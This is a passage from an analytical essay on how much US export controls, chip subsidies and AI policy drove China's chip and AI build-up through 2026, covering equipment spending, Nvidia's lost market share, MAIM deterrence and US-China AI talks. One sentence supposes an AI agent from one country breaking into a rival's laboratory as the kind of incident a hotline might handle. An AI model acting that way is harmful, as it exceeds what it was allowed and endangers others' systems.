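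But even the early plans were written partly with the United States in mind. The 2015 plan mentions rich countries' efforts to bring factories home, and the 2017 plan says that the leading developed countries already treat AI as a matter of national strategy. Chinese planners were reacting to American success before they faced much American hostility. Washington can lift export controls, but it is unlikely to make its technology industry less successful, so American restraint could remove only part of China's motive.

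AI Plus also predates the American AI Action Plan. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced it in March 2024, although its publication a month after the American plan makes it look like a reply. The American plan probably affected China's diplomacy more than its industrial policy, since Beijing's proposal for a cooperation body let it present itself as the more generous partner.

### What export controls changed

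Chan argues that two American decisions accelerated China's chip programme. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. The Biden administration then restricted AI chips and advanced tools in October 2022 and again a year later.

Purchases of chipmaking equipment support this. The figures below come from SEMI, the industry's trade association.

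| Year | Spending on equipment in China | Share of world spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13 billion | 22% |
| 2020 | $19 billion | 26% |
| 2021 | $30 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $28 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $37 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $50 billion | 42% |

Spending in China was flat in 2022 and then rose by about three-quarters in two years, while spending in the rest of the world fell. If China's share had stayed at 26%, it would have spent about $31 billion in 2024. It spent $19 billion more than that, and this difference, nearly two-fifths of China's total, is a rough upper estimate of what the controls added that year. Some of it was stockpiling by companies that expected the next round of controls to stop them from buying, and much of it went into older kinds of chip. The rise from 2019 to 2021 followed the restrictions on Huawei but also coincided with a worldwide chip shortage.

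Chinese buyers of AI chips changed their behaviour even more. Before 2023, according to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market, although the government had promoted domestic chips for years in pursuit of self-sufficiency. By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41% of it. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia until Washington made it an unreliable supplier.

A rising market share can exaggerate Chinese chipmakers' growth, because the controls also cut Nvidia's sales. If Chinese firms had sold 10 chips and Nvidia 90, and Nvidia's sales had then dropped to 14, the Chinese share would have risen from 10% to 42% with no increase in Chinese sales. Chinese output has also grown, however. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned 500,000 AI chips.

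The controls also shaped how Chinese laboratories work. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. CNAS notes that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 just over four months after o1 came out, though DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency largely out of necessity, for example by building models that use only some of their parts for each word.

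But the controls did not create DeepSeek's ambition. The hedge fund behind the company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before October 2022, and Liang said its goal was artificial general intelligence.

Easing one of the controls has done little to reverse these effects. Washington now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Chinese companies may also be under official pressure not to buy, or may not want a chip that Nvidia has since surpassed.

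### Whether China spends a CHIPS Act every year

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for American chip factories partly because, they say, China invests the equivalent of the CHIPS Act in chips every year. The Act provided about $53 billion, including $39 billion to subsidise manufacturing.

China's best-known chip subsidy is much smaller than that. CNAS puts the national chip fund at close to $100 billion, which the government raised in three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Spread over the 12 years to 2026, that is about $8 billion a year, or a sixth of the CHIPS Act's total funding. The third round alone, at $48 billion, is nearly as large as the CHIPS Act, but the fund will take years to invest it.

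The paper's comparison of Chinese investment with the CHIPS Act is a fair measure of how fast China is building, but it misleads about how much more China's government pays. The claim holds if "invests" means everything the industry spends, since equipment purchases alone came to $50 billion in 2024, the last full year before the paper appeared. But that total includes companies' own money and foreign-owned factories in China, while the CHIPS Act figure covers only American public money. It leaves out private investment such as TSMC's plans for Arizona, which alone are worth five times as much. Local government funds, cheap loans and tax breaks would raise the Chinese public total, perhaps by a lot, but nobody outside China has a full account of them.

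### Chinese capacity in late 2026

China makes its best chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older equipment to print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, can produce 7 nm chips this way and has begun to make somewhat more advanced ones. TSMC first made 7 nm chips in volume in 2018. Chan cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but expects commercial use to be years away.

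He also says that Chinese factories aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. Those figures are probably monthly, because the 1.25 million AI chips that Huawei and Cambricon planned for 2026 would need 25,000 wafers, not counting phone chips, even at 50 large processors per wafer with no defects. A monthly output of 100,000 wafers would be more than three times the present output of TSMC's Arizona site, while an annual output of 100,000 would be about a quarter of it.

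By Huawei's specifications, the new Ascend does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so 750,000 of them would equal about 375,000 H100s. That is about 9% of China's installed computing power, which equals roughly 4 million H100s, and about a third of that at Colossus 2, a single American site. Huawei tries to make up for the slower chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. China can probably supply that electricity because, for reasons largely unrelated to American AI policy, it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about four-fifths of it wind and solar.

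Spending by technology companies is far more lopsided. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even so, Chan estimated in April that the best Chinese models were only "several months or more" behind the best American ones, and Schmidt estimated in October that they were about six months behind. Chan attributes the small gap to efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

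Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a US rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Many Chinese companies had been renting chips overseas, so the rule gives them another reason to buy from Huawei.

No public figure exists for China's total spending on military AI. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, about as much as the Pentagon did. The estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts. China's official defence budget grew by 7.1% in 2022 and by 7.2% in each of the next three years, with no visible jump after any American measure. That budget omits some military spending.

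China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of undermining strategic stability by expanding its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces. Chinese interest in military AI also followed the Pentagon's. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in 2017 that its strategists had closely studied the Third Offset, a 2014 Pentagon programme to use robotics and AI against stronger rivals. There is fairly good evidence that American measures motivate Chinese ones, as a spiral would require, but only weak evidence that they have raised Chinese military spending.

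### Superintelligence or wider use

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. AI Plus supports this view because its targets are for adoption, which it wants to reach 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi emphasised self-reliance and practical applications when he addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Chan adds that robots are a priority of the current five-year plan and of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

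Several Chinese companies have larger aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself, which is close to an intelligence recursion. The Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, but the Chinese phrase can also mean ordinary general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot.

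China's spending is the best evidence so far against a state bid for superintelligence. A government that thought the first superintelligence would decide everything would presumably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects, but Beijing has let them spread among many competing companies. A secret project could exist, but it would have to draw on a national stock of chips about a seventh the size of America's. China could also make a bid later, because a country that uses AI agents throughout its economy accumulates the chips and engineers that a bid would need. The party's theory journal was discussing the dangers of an intelligence explosion in November 2026, so Chinese leaders are at least familiar with the idea.

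### Chinese views of MAIM and of American intentions

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works only if China finds an American lead in superintelligence intolerable. In Delaney's version of the argument, the first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is reasonable, since Chinese analysts are clever and have access to the same papers, but it is still a guess. Chinese officials and scholars seem to have published very little on MAIM, and Beijing has issued nothing resembling the red line that deterrence requires.

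Chinese officials have objected to American measures that hold China back, rather than to American laboratories automating their research, which China should fear most according to MAIM. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the November rule "unjustifiably" suppressed China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). When America told its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry replied in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) that China gives equal weight to development and security.

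Chinese strategists may well worry about that in private, and a government planning sabotage has good reason to keep its preparations secret, but those preparations can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

Views of the wider relationship are calmer than the trade disputes suggest. A Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, said Xi's aim at the Beijing summit of May 2026 was a predictable relationship in which Washington does not obstruct China's rise. An analysis of the same talks from Fudan University in Shanghai describes chip controls as a "long game" and suggests that the two sides are looking for a realistic, manageable way to keep talking about AI. If Chinese leaders share this view, they expect competition to continue and mainly want America to stop changing the terms. An American promise to preserve a "decisive" chip advantage would be hard to reconcile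 with such a relationship.

### The September 2026 summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

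The United States and China described the subject of their talks somewhat differently. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government text that calls the same talks a dialogue on "AI". Trump's broad use of "super intelligence" would complicate any talks about banning superintelligence itself.

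Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November his administration wanted to do more, and Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In a single sentence, he said this covered "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

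The incident channel could help with accidents, such as an American agent breaking into a Chinese laboratory. In principle, it could also carry a warning about a suspected intelligence recursion, but neither government has said it would use the channel that way or promised to forgo a bid for superintelligence. The talks have not restrained the rest of the competition. Washington issued its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's ministries said the rule broke the leaders' understandings, but Xi still met Trump.

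### How much of China's effort America caused

China set its aims in chips and AI mostly for its own reasons. By 2014 it already wanted a complete chip industry, and by 2017 it wanted to lead the world in AI. It would probably be putting AI into factories and building power stations under almost any American policy. American measures account for a good part of the speed at which China has built up its chip industry since 2019, including perhaps up to two-fifths of its spending on chipmaking equipment in the peak year of 2024. They also account for most of the switch by Chinese AI companies from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, but for much less of the spending on robots and AI applications.

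China has responded most strongly by far to measures that deny it something. It answered chip controls by substituting domestic products and limiting mineral exports. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, it put export controls on several rare earths. In September 2026 American negotiators were still trying to get shipments back to what the White House called "appropriate levels". The same minerals go into the motors of the drones that Hendrycks and colleagues want America to build, so a measure meant to weaken China ended up obstructing that proposal.

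China has responded comparatively mildly to American chip factories. When Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, Beijing objected mainly to its conditions, which bar subsidised companies from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. This favours Hendrycks and colleagues over their critics, because their competitiveness chapter recommends building chips at home. But their goal of a lasting Western lead in chips also depends on export controls. The Arizona factories have also produced too few chips so far to cause alarm, and China may respond more strongly if they succeed.

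America could use the H200 licences to test how much of the spiral it could still unwind. If Washington kept them open on fixed terms for two or three years and Chinese companies still bought domestic chips of lower quality, China's pursuit of self-sufficiency would no longer depend on American policy. If orders recovered and Beijing cut its chip funds, American restraint would have had some effect. The effect of the factories will be easier to judge after 2027, when Arizona's second plant is running. If China then created a fund or subsidy that cited American production, and Washington had not tightened its controls, that would be the first clear sign that building at home provokes a response by itself.
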